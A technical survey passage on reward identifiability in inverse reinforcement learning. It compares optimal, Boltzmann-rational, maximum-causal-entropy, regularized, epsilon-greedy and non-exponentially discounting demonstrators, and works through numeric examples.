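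Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give a geometric description of the set of rewards that make a policy optimal. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it uses each state-action pair. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and expected return is a linear function on it. A reward makes a policy optimal if no point of the polytope lies further in the reward's direction than the policy's own point. At a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy, the rewards that make the policy optimal form a cone of full dimension if the policy visits every state.

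A policy that gives every action positive probability lies in the interior of the set of policies, so it is optimal only under rewards for which all policies earn the same. These rewards are the n-dimensional family of shaping terms. An observer who assumed that the agent with probability 0.711 was optimal would therefore have to conclude that it is indifferent to where it goes.

Kim and colleagues also consider demonstrators whose return is within a known amount ε of the best possible. Each demonstrator contributes a linear constraint, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints but never enlarge it. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it spends enough of its time, relative to its own ε, on state-action pairs that the others never visited. This approach needs no model of the demonstrator's noise, but someone has to supply ε.

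### Ties and unvisited states

Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, and they call such a policy maximally supportive. The observer can then conclude that an unused action is strictly worse than a used one. This excludes the zero reward, under which every action is optimal, as an explanation of selective behavior.

Under this assumption, the policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ results from such a transformation of R₁ if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

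E[R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. To see why this works, take the maximum of the left side over actions. Every state has an optimal action, so the maximum equals Ψ(s). That is the Bellman equation for R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ must be the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that attain equality are then optimal under R₂, and they are the same actions as under R₁. For the converse, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ.

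Ties between optimal actions give more information about the reward. If m(s) actions are optimal in state s, their values must be equal, which adds m(s) − 1 equations. These equations reduce the dimension of the set of compatible rewards from nk by the sum of m(s) − 1 over all states. The dimension is n when every action is optimal in every state.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that maximal support is a demanding assumption. Without it, rewards no longer fall into separate groups, because the zero reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, even when two of those rewards share none with each other. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal demonstrator who leaves out some optimal actions, by whatever rule, does not even reveal which policies are optimal. An observer who wrongly assumes maximal support may reject an optimal action but will not accept a suboptimal one, so the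 mistake has only a mild consequence for someone who wants a good policy.

Skalse and colleagues also need to assume that the demonstrator's action probabilities depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise an agent indifferent between two actions could encode its whole reward function in the digits of the probability with which it picks one of them.

An observer who sees only trajectories learns even less about the reward, because an optimal agent may avoid states that it could reach. Suppose the agent starts in B, receives a reward of 1 per step there and never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in B is worth 10. Staying in A might give 100 per step, which would make A worth 1,000, as long as the reward for moving from B to A is below −890. The move would then be worth less than −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited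 states can take any value, except that the rewards for transitions into those states may have to compensate for the later rewards there. A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent would sometimes enter A, and the observer would learn how it behaves there.

### Why noisy behavior is more informative

To compare sources of data, Skalse and colleagues look at how each source sorts rewards into groups. Two rewards belong to the same group if the source would produce identical data under both. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if

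f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If each group of f lies inside a group of g, then f is no more ambiguous than g. This relation is called partition refinement, and it holds whenever g is a function of f. The data f are enough to compute a quantity h if and only if f is no more ambiguous than h.

By this standard, a Boltzmann-rational policy is less ambiguous than an optimal one. An observer can infer the optimal actions from the action probabilities, because the optimal actions are the most likely ones in each state, but the reverse is not possible. An MCE policy is also less ambiguous than an optimal one, although its most likely action may be suboptimal. The observer can compute any reward consistent with the MCE policy and solve for that reward's optimal policy. All consistent rewards give the same optimal policy, because they differ only by transformations that preserve optimality.

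A softmax agent, which sometimes makes mistakes, reveals more about its rewards than an optimal agent does. Consider a single state with three actions whose rewards are 3, 2 and 0. An optimal agent always takes the first action, and would do the same if the rewards were 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 0 and 2. A softmax agent with λ = 1 takes the actions with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 when the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 when they are 3, 1 and 0. The order of the probabilities ranks the actions by reward, and the logarithms of their ratios give the differences in reward.

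Comparing options that involve chance requires cardinal information (the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs) as well as ordinal information (their ranking). For example, an even chance of 3 or 0 averages 1.5, which is worse than a sure 2 but better than a sure 1, even though 2 and 1 both rank between 3 and 0. Skalse and Abate prove that data from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator determine how all policies in the environment rank by expected return. Data from an optimal demonstrator generally do not, and they always do so only in environments with one state and two actions.

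The same contrast appears when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge whose log odds of preferring one trajectory segment to another equal β times the difference in their returns. If the judge compares a single step with no step at all, the log odds divided by β equal the reward of that step. A judge who never errs reveals only whether the reward is positive, negative or zero in the same comparison.

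Comparisons made without noise can also provide cardinal information. In one of their examples, a judge who makes no errors is indifferent between taking one action once and taking another twice in a row. The reward of the first action must then be 1 + γ times that of the second.

Whether noise helps identify the reward depends on its form and on knowing the choice probabilities exactly. An agent that erred at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, would reveal no more than an optimal one. A softmax agent with a very low temperature is informative in principle, but learning from it takes many observations. At λ = 0.1, the agent in the two-state example goes to A about once in 8,100 choices, and until it does, its behavior looks the same as an optimal agent's.

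The order is only partial because some sources are incomparable. For example, shaping changes action values, but some forms of it leave the total returns of complete trajectories unchanged, while successor redistribution can change those returns but does not change action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

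### Inverting a Boltzmann-rational policy

Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies occupy the same place in the order because both determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Two rewards therefore have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they have the same MCE policy. But a given policy may still correspond to different sets of rewards under the two models.

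To invert the Boltzmann-rational policy, take logarithms of its definition:

λ log π(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − λ log Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/λ).

The last term is the same for every action in the state. The largest value of Q*(s,a) is V*(s), so taking the maximum over actions gives

λ max_b log π(b|s) = V*(s) − λ log Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/λ).

Subtracting this equation from the previous one removes the unknown sum:

λ( log π(a|s) − max_b log π(b|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

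The left side is observable and the right side is the optimal advantage. Replacing Q*(s,a) by R(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ( log π(a|s) − max_b log π(b|s) ) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')].

As in the MCE case, any function v can serve as V*. With that reward, the maximum of R(s,a) + γE[v(s')] over actions is v(s), because the bracket is zero for the most likely action and at most zero for the rest. Thus v solves the Bellman equation and is the optimal value function. The Boltzmann-rational model, like the MCE model, can therefore account for every policy that gives all actions positive probability.

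The only change from the MCE inversion is that log π(a|s) minus its maximum replaces log π(a|s). For the same v, the Boltzmann answer exceeds the MCE answer by

c(s) = −λ log max_b π(b|s),

a function of the state alone. It is close to zero where the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action and reaches λ log k where it chooses uniformly among k actions. The MCE model expects the demonstrator to value a state with many good options for the variety itself. The Boltzmann-rational model has no such motive, so it attributes the demonstrator's attraction to the state to extra reward.

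Both consistent sets are n-dimensional and parallel, so they either coincide or have no reward in common. They coincide when c(s) is a shaping term, as in the two-state example, where the larger probability is 0.711 in both states and c is therefore a constant, 0.341. When c varies between states, they usually do not.

### An agent that prefers to have options

Suppose an agent begins in a start state, moves to L or R, takes one action there and returns to the start. The moves from the start have reward 0. L has two actions, both with reward 0, and R has two actions, one with reward 0 and one with reward −5. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

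An optimal agent is indifferent between L and R, because each offers an action that pays 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent therefore goes to each half the time. For an MCE agent, L is worth log 2 ≈ 0.693 plus the discounted value of returning to the start, while R is worth only log(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.007 plus the same amount. The difference is 0.686, or 0.618 after discounting, and the agent goes to L with probability

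1 / (1 + e^(−0.618)) ≈ 0.650.

The table shows what two observers would infer from this MCE agent. Each column of rewards gives one reward function from the consistent set, with shaping chosen so that the moves from the start and the better action in R have reward 0.

| Choice | Probability | MCE reading | Boltzmann reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start to L | 0.650 | 0 | 0 |
| From the start to R | 0.350 | 0 | 0 |
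| Each action in L | 0.500 | 0 | 0.686 |
| Better action in R | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse action in R | 0.007 | −5 | −5 |

Under the Boltzmann reading, the preference for options becomes an extra reward of about 0.69 in L. Shaping cannot reconcile the two columns, because a round trip through L and one through R begin and end in the same state, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount. Under the MCE reading, the better trip through R has the same return as a trip through L, but under the Boltzmann reading its return is 0.618 lower.

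The mistake can change which policy looks best. If the better action in R gave a reward of 0.3 instead of 0, an optimal agent would always go to R, but the MCE agent would still go to L 59% of the time. Interpreting this behavior as Boltzmann-rational would make the inferred reward in L 0.388 higher than the better reward in R. An agent optimized for the inferred reward would always go to L and lose 0.3 in true reward on every round trip.

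An observer who assumes the MCE model also infers the wrong rewards from a Boltzmann-rational agent. With the original rewards, this agent chooses L and R equally often. The observer expects the extra options in L to make the agent favor L, and so infers a penalty of 0.686 in L to explain the equal split.

Which model is more plausible depends on why a demonstrator would value having options. Skalse and Abate defend the MCE model with the example of a traveler who might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would have bad consequences. In the L and R example, avoiding mistakes explains little of the agent's preference. The agent takes the bad action in R on 0.7% of visits, which lowers its average reward by 0.033 per visit. The remaining 0.653 of the 0.686 difference comes from the entropy bonus.

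This bonus also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If the two actions in L were pressing the same button with the left or the right hand, the MCE model would still predict an attraction to L. Listing an action twice affects Boltzmann-rational choice only in the state where the duplicate occurs, because it does not raise that state's optimal value.

Both models fit the observed policy exactly, so observing it for longer cannot distinguish them, but changing the available actions can. If one of the two actions in L were removed, an MCE agent with the rewards in the third column would go to L slightly less than half the time, while a Boltzmann-rational agent with the rewards in the fourth column would still go there 65% of the time.

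### Inverting the trajectory-level law

To find the action probabilities that the 2008 trajectory-level law implies over a finite number of undiscounted steps, work backwards and add up the weights of all possible continuations from each state. The logarithm of this sum, times λ, acts as the value of the state:

Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + λ log E[exp(V_{t+1}(s')/λ)]

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ).

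When the dynamics are deterministic, there is only one next state, so the exponential and the logarithm in the first line cancel, leaving the soft Bellman equation. Gleave and Toyer also require a fixed starting state for the two trajectory distributions to agree. If the agent started in L or R with equal probability, made one choice and stopped, the law with λ = 1 would have 67% of the trajectories start in L, as if the agent could influence where it started.

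With random transitions, log E[exp] replaces the expectation over next-state values. This gives extra weight to good outcomes. If the next-state values are normally distributed, the result exceeds their mean by their variance divided by 2λ. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) calls this estimate optimistic and shows that fixing the transition and starting probabilities at their true values restores the expectation.

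An observer who applies the law only to action probabilities can invert it in the same way as the MCE model. For a reward that may change from step to step,

R_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − λ log E[exp(v_{t+1}(s')/λ)],

where v_t is any function of the state at each step and is zero after the last one. The value function is as free as before, but a different reward accompanies each choice of v. Recall the MCE agent that chooses equally often between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss for 0 or 2. With λ = 1, log E[exp] values the toss at 1.434. An observer who knows the payments and applies this formula must explain the equal frequencies by a dislike of tossing coins worth 0.434.

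### Does this law assume a myopic demonstrator?

Cao and colleagues remark that the trajectory-level model implicitly makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(R(s,a)). If so, many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one that considers only immediate reward.

The remark describes the law incorrectly. If the agent in the L and R example makes a single trip without discounting, the two trajectories through L each have weight 1, and those through R have weights 1 and e⁻⁵. Under the law, the agent therefore goes to L with probability 2/3.007 ≈ 0.665. A myopic agent would choose L and R with probability 1/2 each, because their immediate rewards are equal.

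Cao and colleagues make a more defensible point in their appendix on guided cost learning, an algorithm that fits a trajectory-level model to demonstrations. They suppose that the demonstrations come from an MCE agent with λ = 1, that the model includes the true transition probabilities, and that the reward may change over time. The model then reproduces the distribution of trajectories exactly if the estimated reward is log π_t(a|s), up to a constant at each step. Looking ahead makes no difference under this log-policy reward, so the estimated reward can be myopic even if the demonstrator plans ahead.

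Whether the true reward fits as well as the log-policy reward depends on the dynamics. Two rewards give the same trajectory distribution under the law if their totals differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, shaping changes every total by the same amount, so both rewards fit. With random transitions, the true reward fits only if all possible outcomes of each action have the same soft value.

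The coin toss violates this condition. Suppose the agent collects its payment in one of two states, heads or tails, one of which pays 2 and the other 0. It reaches each equally often, so the trajectory-level fit must assign them the same reward, which excludes the true payments. An observer using the MCE model could not determine the difference between the two payments, but the true payments would remain in the consistent set. If the coin became biased and paid 2 with probability 0.8, the MCE agent would choose the toss 65% of the time, while the fitted reward would still predict 50%.

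## Other noise models and non-exponential discounting

Boltzmann-rational, soft-optimal and trajectory-level demonstrators all use an exponential to turn values into choice probabilities. An observer only needs the probabilities to change whenever the gaps between action values change, so the function need not be exponential. Some plausible kinds of noise lack this property for large gaps or for all gaps, so the behavior contains less information about the reward. The results so far also assume that the demonstrator weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, which is doubtful for people.

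### Penalties other than entropy

A soft-optimal agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied a larger class of agents, which maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) − Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

The regularizer Ω is a penalty that depends on the action probabilities in a state. It is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic function, so each reward has exactly one best policy. Setting Ω to −λ times the entropy gives the soft-optimal agent.

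In a state with action values q(a), the agent picks the probabilities p(a) that maximize Σ_a p(a)q(a) − Ω(p). The maximum, as a function of q, is the convex conjugate Ω*(q). It takes the place of the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')], with V(s) = Ω*(Q(s,·)).

The policy is the gradient of Ω*, a standard lemma that *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) restates for this setting. If q(a) rises by a tiny amount, the agent collects the increase with probability p(a), so the maximum Ω*(q) rises by p(a) times that amount, and adjusting the probabilities adds only a much smaller gain. For entropy, Ω* is the log-sum-exp and its gradient is the softmax.

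Adding a constant to every action value in a state raises the maximum by that constant and does not change the action probabilities. The behavior of this kind of agent can therefore identify its action values, at best, up to one constant per state.

### Reading the action values back

Suppose that every action has positive probability. As in the entropy case, a little extra probability must then be worth the same on every action, so q(a) minus the slope of Ω in the direction of p(a) is the same for all actions. Write Ω'_a for this slope. Combining the condition with V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)) gives

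Q(s,a) − V(s) = Ω'_a − Σ_b π(b|s)Ω'_b + Ω(π(·|s)).

The observer can compute the right side, call it t(s,a), from the policy. Replacing Q(s,a) by immediate reward plus discounted value then gives the familiar form

R(s,a) = t(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where v is any function of the state. For entropy, t(s,a) is λ log π(a|s).

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) derived t in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and proved that it always explains the demonstrator's policy. With t as the reward, maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing a discounted sum of divergences from the demonstrator's policy, which is zero only for that policy. They also proved that potential shaping preserves the solution, but left open whether other rewards also explain the policy.

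In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) obtained the same inversion from the conjugate. They concluded that their conditions for identifying a reward from several demonstrators hold for every strongly convex, differentiable regularizer Ω, because changing Ω changes only the term that depends on the policy.

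For example, Ω(p) = −λ Σ_a log p(a) penalizes small probabilities heavily and gives a choice rule without an exponential. With two actions, the gap between their values is λ(1/p₂ − 1/p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the better action. If an agent with λ = 1 chooses B with probability 0.711, the gap is 2.05, compared with 0.9 for a soft-optimal agent with the same choice probabilities. The two models therefore imply different rewards, but each leaves exactly n free numbers.

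### Agents that leave actions out

Strong convexity is not enough for Rolland and colleagues' conclusion. Take the quadratic regularizer Ω(p) = (λ/2) Σ_a p(a)² and two actions whose values differ by Δ ≥ 0. The agent chooses the better action with probability

1/2 + Δ/(2λ) if Δ ≤ λ, and 1 if Δ > λ.

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) derives this rule for λ = 1, as a replacement for the softmax in machine-learning models. The cutoff exists because moving the last bit of probability to the better action raises the penalty at a rate of only λ, which a gap larger than λ always outweighs.

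In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a reward of 1 for being in B again produces a gap of 0.9. This agent goes to B 95% of the time, so the observer can recover the gap exactly. Once the reward in B reaches 1.11, the gap reaches 1 and the agent always goes to B. Rewards of 2 and 2,000 then produce the same behavior, so the observer learns only that the reward is at least 1.11 higher in B. This is still more than the observer would learn from an optimal agent.

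With more actions, the rule subtracts a common threshold from the scaled values and replaces negative results with zero (*Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, 2019). For action values of 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 2, the scaled values are 1.5, 1 and 0 and the threshold is 0.75, so the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The observer can recover the gap of 1 between the first two actions' values, but the third action's value could be anything up to 1.5.

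Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the complete set of consistent rewards for any convex regularizer, which settles the question that Jeon and colleagues left open. For a differentiable Ω and a demonstrator that visits every state, their result amounts to

R(s,a) = t(s,a) − D(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

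where D, as in the formula for an optimal demonstrator, is zero for the actions the agent uses and any non-negative number for the others. That formula is the special case t = 0. With entropy, the agent uses every action, so D vanishes.

A sparse policy lies between these cases. In a state s where the agent uses m(s) actions, the observer gets m(s) − 1 equations and only lower bounds on how much worse the unused actions are. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, an agent that used three actions in every state would leave 300 dimensions of the reward free, compared with 100 for a soft-optimal agent.

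Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that this loss cannot occur if the regularizer's slope becomes infinite as the policy approaches one that leaves an action out. Entropy meets this condition because its bonus per unit of probability grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. For two options, *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) gives a matching criterion from classification theory: a cutoff exists exactly when the penalty has finite slopes at probabilities 0 and 1.

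The failure can be mild. The Tsallis entropies, a family that includes both the quadratic and the ordinary entropy, correspond to

Ω(p) = λ( Σ_a p(a)^q − 1 ) / ( q(q − 1) ).

At q = 2 this is the quadratic regularizer up to a constant, and as q falls to 1 it approaches −λ times the ordinary entropy. With two actions, the cutoff lies at a gap of λ/(q − 1), which is λ for the quadratic and 10λ at q = 1.1. At a gap of 10λ, a softmax agent would choose the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices, so an observer with a realistic amount of data would hardly notice the difference.

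An advantage of sparse models, such as those with a quadratic regularizer, is that a finite reward can explain why the demonstrator never takes an action, whereas a softmax requires a reward of minus infinity. If people do rule some options out, the loss of information about those options reflects how they choose.

A rule that limits the agent's choices has a similar effect, even when the agent is soft-optimal. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two actions have rewards 0 and 2 and λ = 1, so an unrestricted agent takes the better one 88% of the time. A safety rule caps this at 75%. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the better action's reward is at least log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher, because any larger difference would also lead the agent to choose it 75% of the time.

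### ε-greedy demonstrators

An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q* with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all k actions. Each inferior action has probability ε/k, whether slightly worse or disastrous, so the policy identifies only the best action even though it gives every action positive probability. The set of consistent rewards is therefore the same full-dimensional set as for an optimal demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues exclude both kinds of demonstrator from their results for this reason.

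Suppose the agent in the two-state example goes to B 95% of the time. If it is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, the gap could be any positive number. If it has a quadratic regularizer with λ = 1, the gap is 0.9, and if it is soft-optimal with λ = 1, the gap is log 19 ≈ 2.94.

Like a softmax agent, an ε-greedy agent eventually reaches every reachable state, so an observer who sees only trajectories learns the best action even in states that an optimal agent would avoid. The observer learns nothing about how good those states are beyond what the rankings imply.

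### Agents whose preferences change over time

If discounting is not exponential, the demonstrator may no longer want to carry out its own plans. Let d(t) be the weight an agent gives to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γᵗ, and hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + ct) for some positive c. Much research in the behavioral sciences suggests that the hyperbolic form describes people and other animals better than the exponential form. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the Boltzmann-rational model to arbitrary discount functions.

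In their example, a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. After buying, the person can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. Exercise leads to the benefits, which have a reward of 30. With c = 1, the discount weights on successive rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

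Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. For other discount functions, "optimal" can mean several things:

- A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the best plan from its current state and takes the first step, without foreseeing that it may later abandon the plan. It buys the membership and then goes home.
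- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and takes the best action given those choices. It goes home at once.

The naive action value Q_N(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the best plan from the next state, with future rewards weighted by d(1), d(2) and so on. The sophisticated value Q_S(s,a) uses the same weights but is computed from the actions the agent will actually take, with ties broken evenly. The Boltzmann-naive and Boltzmann-sophisticated policies apply a softmax to these values. With β = 1, both agents exercise with probability 0.269 once they are at the gym, but the naive agent buys the membership with probability 0.731 and the sophisticated agent with probability 0.269.

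### What these agents reveal

Ordinary potential shaping lowers every optimal action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). Skalse and Abate use this effect as a definition. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, for some function Φ,

Q_N(s,a) under the second reward = Q_N(s,a) under the first − Φ(s)

for all states and actions. Sophisticated potential shaping is the same relation for Q_S. A Boltzmann-naive policy determines the reward up to naive potential shaping, and a Boltzmann-sophisticated policy determines it up to sophisticated potential shaping.

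These theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, because the only change to the action values that leaves a softmax policy the same is adding a constant to all of them in a given state. The more informative result is that a suitably shaped reward exists for every Φ. Skalse and Abate construct it backwards from the end of the episode, choosing rewards in each state that produce the required action values. For rewards R(s,a), this again leaves one free number per state.

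No simple formula replaces γΦ(s') − Φ(s), as the gym example illustrates. Suppose Φ is 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the resulting rewards. The reward for going home is always 0.

| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| After naive shaping | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After sophisticated shaping | −1 | −1 | 0 |

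In both shaped versions, exercise is still worth −1 at the gym. Under exponential discounting, a potential in one state would change only the rewards for entering and leaving that state. Here, naive shaping also changes the reward for buying, one step earlier. The naive buyer expected to follow a plan worth 2 after the purchase. That plan is no longer attractive, so the reward for buying must rise by 2. The sophisticated buyer never expected to exercise, so the reward for buying stays the same.

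A Boltzmann-naive person therefore behaves the same way whether exercise brings a large delayed benefit or none. The difference matters to an adviser who wants to know what the person would do if they were more patient. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, exercise at the gym is worth −16 + 27 = 11 with the original reward and −1 with either shaped reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator's and adviser's discount functions give different weights to the next step, then for every reward there is another that produces the same demonstrations but a different optimal policy for the adviser. This holds in every episodic environment where the agent's actions affect the probability of reaching at least one non-terminal state. The proof adds x to the reward for entering such a state and subtracts x/d(1) from the rewards for leaving it, where d is the demonstrator's discount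 function. These changes cancel for the demonstrator but not for the adviser. If the discount functions agree on the next step and differ only later, the same ambiguity still arises in some environments.

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL cannot identify the correct optimal policy for agents who discount non-exponentially. This conclusion assumes that the correct policy is the one that is optimal under exponential discounting. The same theorem applies when an exponential demonstrator has γ = 0.5 and the adviser has γ = 0.9. In both cases, the observer can still predict the demonstrator's behavior in the same environment. But non-exponential discounting adds an ambiguity that remains even when the adviser adopts the demonstrator's discount function. In the gym example, a resolute person would exercise under the original reward, but would buy the membership and go home under the naively shaped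 reward. An observer cannot tell from a naive person's choices which plan would be worth sticking to.

The results for naive and sophisticated agents require episodes of bounded length, because hyperbolic discount weights sum to infinity and values may not exist in a process that never ends. Skalse and Abate give no exact characterization for resolute agents, whose action in a state can depend on when they reach it.

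They also take the discount function as known. Economists have tried to infer it together with the utilities, usually in a quasi-hyperbolic form, where one extra factor reduces the weight of all future rewards relative to the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this for sophisticated agents, who foresee their own present bias, using exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that limit how utility may vary between choices or states. Several discount functions may still fit, and how many depends on the number of choice periods when the horizon is finite and on the number of states when it is infinite. The method relies on the agents' foresight and does not extend readily to naive agents.

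## When the transition dynamics identify a state-only reward

To infer discount functions, economists use exclusion restrictions that limit how utility may vary between choices or states. The same kind of restriction can identify the reward of an ordinary soft-optimal demonstrator, up to an additive constant, when the discount factor is known. Machine-learning researchers often assume a state-only reward R(s), which depends on the agent's state but not on its action there. This assumption can reduce the n free parameters that a policy leaves in a reward R(s,a) to that single constant. Whether it does depends on how much the agent's actions change where it goes next.

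### Reading values from choice frequencies

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, λ times the log odds between two actions equals the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted difference in the expected value v of the next state. If the reward is state-only, the first difference is zero:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] ).

The log odds then measure differences in future value directly.

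In the two-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log odds of going to B are 0.9. Each action leads to its destination with certainty, so the equation for state A is 0.9 = 0.9(v(B) − v(A)), which gives v(B) − v(A) = 1. State B gives the same equation. Both states offer the same choices and the same future, so R(B) − R(A) = v(B) − v(A) = 1. Of the four rewards in the earlier table, only the payoff of 1 for being in B is state-only. The payoff of 0.9 for choosing B fits the data equally well, and only the assumption that reward depends on the state alone excludes it.

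Cao and colleagues collect these comparisons into one linear system. Fix a reference action a₀ and let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The system is

λ( log π(a|·) − log π(a₀|·) ) = γ(T_a − T_a₀)v for every action a,

where each side lists one number per state. They prove that some state-only reward explains the policy if and only if the system has a solution v. In one direction, the soft value function of such a reward solves the system, by the equation above. In the other, if v is a solution, then λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] has the same value for every action in a state. It is therefore a state-only reward, and it produces the policy because every reward of this form does.

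The system has no solution for most policies. With 100 states and five actions, it has 400 equations for 100 unknown values, so the data can rule out a state-only reward, although they cannot rule out a reward R(s,a). If the log odds of going to B were 0.9 in state A and 0.5 in state B, the two equations would require value differences of 1 and 0.56. Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause such conflicts. Cao and colleagues suggest solving the system by least squares in that case, which keeps the inferred reward's dependence on the action small. In this example, least squares would give a value difference of 0.78.

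### When the solution is unique

If v and v + κ both solve the system, then in every state κ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes, so the agent's choices provide no information about κ. Constant functions always have this property, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy identifies the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no other functions have it.

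Replacing v by v + κ changes the reward in state s by κ(s) − γE[κ(s')]. A constant κ changes the reward by the same amount in every state. If κ is not constant, let M be its largest value and m its smallest. The reward changes by at least (1 − γ)M in a state where κ equals M, and by at most (1 − γ)m in a state where κ equals m. Since γ < 1 and M > m, the first change is larger than the second, so the old and new rewards do not differ by a constant.

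Cao and colleagues state this result for γ = 0 as well, but it needs a positive discount factor. When the reward depends only on the current state, an agent with γ = 0 values every action equally, so it chooses uniformly and its choices give no information about the reward.

When the transition probabilities are known, the condition is easy to check by stacking the matrices T_a − T_a₀ vertically and computing the rank of the result, which is the number of independent equations. The set of consistent state-only rewards has dimension n minus this rank, so the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is n − 1.

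Rolland and colleagues point out that the same rank condition answers a different question. Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators share an environment and a reward R(s,a) but have different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Shaping with u₁ for the first and u₂ for the second changes the reward in the same way only if

u₁(s) − u₂(s) = E[γ₁u₁(s') − γ₂u₂(s')|s,a] for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂ must be a function that an observer cannot detect from choices. If only constant functions are undetectable, then u₁ and u₂ are constant, and the two policies identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues found that this condition held in a 100-cell gridworld (a simulated grid that an agent moves through) with noisy moves. In that environment, an observer could use either a second demonstrator or the state-only assumption to identify the reward.

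### Linked states

The best-known condition on the dynamics predates this rank test. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) aimed to infer "disentangled" rewards, meaning rewards that still produce the right behavior after the dynamics change.

A shaped reward can give the wrong policy when the dynamics change. For example, the payoff of 0.9 for choosing B no longer gives the right policy once "go to B" leaves the agent in A. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only too.

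One guarantee that a state-only reward is the true one up to a constant assumes that the dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked.

In a deterministic environment, each action in a state s leads to exactly one next state. A function κ that cannot be detected from the agent's choices must therefore have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If chains of these links connect all the states, κ is constant everywhere.

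Gleave and Toyer give a two-state cycle, in which A always leads to B and B to A, as an environment that fails the condition. An environment that offers choices can also fail. In the earlier example, an agent moves from a start state to L or R and then returns. L and R are linked, but neither is linked to the start. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in the start state and subtracting 1 from the rewards in both L and R does not change the agent's choices. Its behavior can show which of L and R it prefers, but not whether it prefers being in either of them to being at the start.

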